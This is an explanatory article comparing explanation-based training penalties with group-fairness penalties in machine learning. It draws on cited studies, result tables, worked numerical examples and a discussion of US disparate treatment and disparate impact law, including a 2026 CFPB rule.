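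Removing group labels from the model's inputs doesn't avoid this. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use group labels in training but produce a model that doesn't take them as input. It shows that when other inputs correlate with the group, such a model uses them to treat the groups differently anyway, and also discriminates between members of the same group.

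In the merit example, suppose the model has a proxy for group, equal to the group plus random noise, and can close the gap by giving the proxy a weight of −0.4. If two people in the same group have equal merit but their proxies differ by 0.5, their predictions will then differ by 0.2 only because of the noise.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a realistic example. A model without access to gender could reach parity by favouring people who study human-computer interaction, a field that more women have historically chosen, over people who study machine learning. A measure meant to help women would then disadvantage women in machine learning. The paper warns that the incentives this creates could amplify the injustice the method is supposed to address.

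### Matched pairs on seven datasets

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Ziming Wang, Huang, Tang and Yao (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. For each person in the training data, they find the most similar person in the other group. They then compute the gradient of the model's output for both people and penalise the difference:

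penalty = average over pairs of Σⱼ | gradientⱼ for one person − gradientⱼ for the other |

The sum is over all inputs j. If the gradients are (0.5, 0.2) for a man and (0.3, 0.4) for the matched woman, that pair's penalty is 0.4. The loss is the cross-entropy plus half the average penalty.

This penalty doesn't directly forbid the use of gender. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for everyone, so the penalty would be zero even if gender had a large weight. The researchers therefore checked the result with the Shapley-based test described earlier, where a p-value near 1 indicates similar explanations.

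The researchers trained small neural networks ten times on each of six real datasets and one artificial one. Three of the real datasets showed little bias, so the researchers resampled them to increase the gap between groups. An asterisk marks these three.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: penalty | p-value: ordinary | p-value: penalty | Parity gap: ordinary | Parity gap: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
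| Adult (income) | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.013 | 0.747 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Bank (deposits)* | 86.2% | 83.0% | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.150 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.1% | 68.3% | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Default (credit)* | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| KDD (census)* | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.104 | 0.026 |
| LSAT (law students) | 89.9% | 89.5% | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.201 | 0.063 |
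| Artificial | 88.6% | 87.2% | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.222 |
| Mean | 84.4% | 83.5% | 0.158 | 0.917 | 0.191 | 0.122 |

The explanations became much more similar on every dataset, and the Shapley values of the sensitive attribute, which the loss didn't act on, fell almost to zero. The average parity gap fell by more than a third, although the loss didn't measure it. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and average training time roughly doubled, from 4.2 to 8.6 seconds.

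The exception was COMPAS, where the gap rose to 0.261. The ordinary model there already passed the test for similar explanations, so the penalty had little direct use of race to remove.

Ziming Wang and colleagues then trained models with three methods that target demographic parity: a penalty in the loss, a constraint on training, and adversarial debiasing. All three greatly reduced the parity gap but left the explanations different across groups. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the ordinary models had similar explanations for both groups, these methods made the explanations diverge.

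The Shapley values show why. In the ordinary models, the effect of the sensitive attribute either favoured the advantaged group or did not clearly favour either group. After training for parity, it favoured the disadvantaged group under all three methods, as the weight of −0.4 did in the merit example. The paper describes this as one bias offsetting another.

They confirmed the pattern by changing the weight on the sensitive attribute by hand in logistic models. A parity gap remained at a weight of zero. The gap narrowed as the weight moved in favour of the disadvantaged group, then widened again once the weight overcorrected.

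They also conclude that an unfair decision process affects outcomes more than bias in the data does. The evidence for this is weak, because they deliberately made the processes unfair by rewarding differences in explanations, and so controlled the degree of unfairness. Instead of a parity penalty, they propose removing bias from the data first and then training a model with consistent reasons. For the first step on real data, they used a method that hides group membership, which could also remove legitimate differences between groups.

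### Fairness and rationales in text classifiers

For text, there is less evidence that better explanations and fairer outcomes go together. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained RoBERTa models on two tasks. The first was to identify a person's occupation from five medical ones using a short biography, with 8,000 training examples and gender as the sensitive attribute. The second was to predict which article of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, with 3,500 training cases, grouped by whether the state was Eastern European.

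They tested five methods meant to improve fairness. One oversamples under-represented groups, another replaces gendered words with neutral ones, a third gives more weight to groups with high losses, a fourth penalises large logits, and the fifth penalises predictions that a second classifier expects to be correct. None of them directly penalises violations of parity or equalized odds.

They also tested three rationale extractors, in which one network selects part of the text and another predicts the answer from that part alone. The extractors learned to select whatever predicts the label and never trained on human rationales, so the results don't cover models that learn from people's reasons.

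The table gives some of the results. The gap is the difference in F1 between the two groups. The match is the percentage of the reference words or paragraphs that the model also ranked highest.

| Method | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: gap | Biographies: match | Court cases: F1 | Court cases: gap | Court cases: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.1 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 83.5 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
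| Gender-neutral words | 87.8 | 4.2 | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| Penalty on large logits | 87.9 | 1.0 | 49.4 | 84.9 | 2.9 | 49.9 |
| Basic extractor | 85.3 | 1.7 | 45.7 | 81.8 | 0.6 | 57.1 |
| Extractor with an adversary | 86.4 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 83.1 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
| Extractor with attention | 86.1 | 3.0 | 50.7 | 82.8 | 0.8 | 50.9 |

No method both narrowed the performance gap between groups and improved the match between the model's explanations and human rationales on either dataset. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. The data support only a weaker conclusion, because the ordinary models had small gaps to begin with, only 100 biographies had human rationales, and a program had extracted the rationales for the court cases.

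Removing a forbidden reason helped in a more extreme test, in which Brandl and colleagues kept only female nurses and psychologists and only male surgeons, dentists and physicians in the training biographies. With ordinary training, F1 on the test set was 45.9 for men and 34.6 for women, and the model identified no male nurses correctly. Replacing the gendered words raised F1 to 81.7 for men and 82.1 for women. The three other methods they tried in this test still had an F1 of zero for male nurses.

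On the ordinary biographies, the same replacement increased the gap from 2.0 to 4.2, even though it made gender harder to recover. A classifier trained on the model's internal representations identified gender in 65% of cases, compared with 93% for the ordinary model. Hiding gender helped greatly when gender was the main source of error, but otherwise reducing the information about gender didn't make performance more equal.

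Talukdar and colleagues combined human rationales with adversarial debiasing in a single loss, which they call Fair-REF:

loss = task loss + 0.2 × rationale loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss

The rationale loss trains the model to predict which words HateXplain's annotators highlighted. The adversary learns to identify which group a post targets from the model's internal representation of the post instead of its prediction. Training reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the main model, so the model learns representations that make the group harder to identify.

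The earlier figures from their component test used integrated gradients. The table gives the results with Shapley-based attributions, along with accuracy.

| Loss | Accuracy | Match with highlights | Gap in match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.8% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Task and rationales | 75.6% | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| Task and adversary | 75.9% | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.52 | 0.020 |

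As before, rationales mainly improved the match and the adversary mainly equalised it across groups. But "gap" here refers to the quality of explanations. The study doesn't report group differences in false positives or false negatives, so it can't show whether rationales or the adversary made moderation decisions fairer. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper gives ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy as 69.2% in one place and 74.8% in another.

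### What each approach needs and can guarantee

A fairness penalty requires group labels for the training data. An explanation penalty often doesn't, but unlike a fairness penalty it requires a reference rationale, for which a list of identity words or forbidden columns is enough. After training, neither method requires a person's group unless the model takes it as an input.

A small group may also provide too few labeled examples. In a training batch of 64 people, a group that makes up 10% of the population has about six members. If a third of them have a positive label, the equalized odds penalty for the group's positive cases depends on about two people. A developer may need larger batches or running averages across batches.

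Methods that match explanations across groups need group labels too, and some of them are close to fairness penalties in practice. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, trained boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. A simple auditor model predicts the trees' scores from group membership alone, and the loss penalises the Shapley values that the auditor gives to the group:

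auditor's prediction = β × group + constant

Shapley value of group for one person = β × (that person's group − average group)

With two groups coded as 0 and 1, β is the difference between their average scores, so the penalty is the squared parity gap multiplied by a constant. In the merit example, this penalty would push w to −0.4, whereas a penalty on the model's own use of the group would push w to zero. The results differ because the two penalties are based on explanations of different models.

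Unlike explanation-based supervision, a fairness penalty acts directly on the gap between groups. A developer can therefore check directly whether it has worked, even when the gap comes from proxies that nobody has identified. However, the result applies only to the chosen fairness measure. On the Adult dataset, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that a parity penalty reduced the demographic parity gap to 1.3 points but left an equalized odds gap of 20.2 points. The paper's proposed penalty brought both gaps to between 2 and 2.5 points, with slightly higher accuracy.

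Other conflicts are unavoidable. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation* (2026) cites proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that equalized odds is incompatible with calibration when groups have different rates of positive labels. Calibration means that a score has the same meaning for everyone, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. (Perfect predictions are an exception.)

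Suppose a lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both of two groups. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second would repay. For every 100 applicants in each group, the lender approves 50 in the first, of whom 40 (80%) repay, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 (50%) repay. The lender satisfies equalized odds, but approval is a much weaker sign of repayment in the second group.

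At best, an explanation penalty ensures that the model makes little use of the marked inputs, and only if the attribution is faithful. It doesn't guarantee any particular outcome, and proxies can still produce much of a gap between groups. Its advantage is that, unlike a parity penalty, it can leave a legitimate difference between groups in place.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment is the direct use of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact is the unequal effects of a neutral rule. Lipton and colleagues apply the same distinction to algorithms.

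An explanation penalty on race or gender addresses unequal treatment, while a parity penalty addresses unequal impact. A parity penalty can reduce unequal impact by creating unequal treatment, as the weight of −0.4 does. A model trained with an explanation penalty can ignore race and still have very unequal effects.

Some legal tests measure outcomes in almost the same way as a parity penalty. Ziming Wang and colleagues cite 1978 US guidelines on selecting employees, under which the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30% of male applicants, it should select at least 24% of female applicants. They also cite Wachter and colleagues, who found that some tests of indirect discrimination in European courts correspond to demographic parity.

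The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of selection rates, while the penalty uses their difference. If an employer selects 5% of men and 3% of women, the difference is only two percentage points, but the women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the rule's 80% threshold. A developer who cares about this rule should check the ratio as well as the penalty.

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the legal position for US lenders by publishing a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact, with an effective date of July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation had excluded disparate impact, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows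 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading.

If courts accept the rule, a lender would have less legal reason under that Act to use a parity penalty, while an explanation penalty on race or gender would still address disparate treatment. The rule also limits how lenders can deliberately help particular groups. NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, reports that it practically stops for-profit lenders from offering special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These points don't settle whether a particular model is lawful, because neither a loss term nor an attribution is a legal test.

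### When to use each, and when to combine them

An explanation penalty makes most sense when someone can identify a clearly wrong reason for a model's predictions and the remaining differences between groups may be legitimate. In hate speech classification, for example, posts about one group may be hateful more often than posts about another. An explanation penalty may also be the only option when a developer has no reliable group labels.

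A fairness penalty is easier to justify than explanation supervision when bias reaches the decision through many proxies, or when the measured differences between groups are suspect. Developers can't mark every clue to gender in a browsing history, but they can measure the resulting gap if they have group labels. If the outcome labels are trustworthy, an equalized odds penalty is usually easier to defend than a parity penalty because of Hardt and colleagues' objections to parity.

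Popoola and Sheppard found only a weak link between equal outcomes and similar explanations, so a developer who wants both probably has to train for both. This is the main argument for joint losses such as their FAIRX.

How well the penalties work together depends on why the groups differ. In the earlier proxy example, merit was equal across groups. A penalty on the group input removed only half of the gap because the model switched to a proxy with a weight of 0.5. Adding a parity penalty would push that weight towards zero. The model would then depend only on merit, with no gap between the groups, so both penalties could be fully satisfied.

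When average merit differs by 0.4, they conflict. Suppose that the loss penalises both the weight on the group and the remaining gap:

penalty = λ₁ w² + λ₂ (0.4 + w)²

Without the task loss, the minimum is at w = −0.4 × λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂). If the λs are equal, w is −0.2. The groups' average predictions then differ by 0.2, and two people with equal merit but from different groups get predictions 0.2 apart. Tuning the λs only moves the model between equal treatment and equal outcomes, so the developer first has to decide whether the 0.4 gap is a real difference in merit or an error in how merit was measured.
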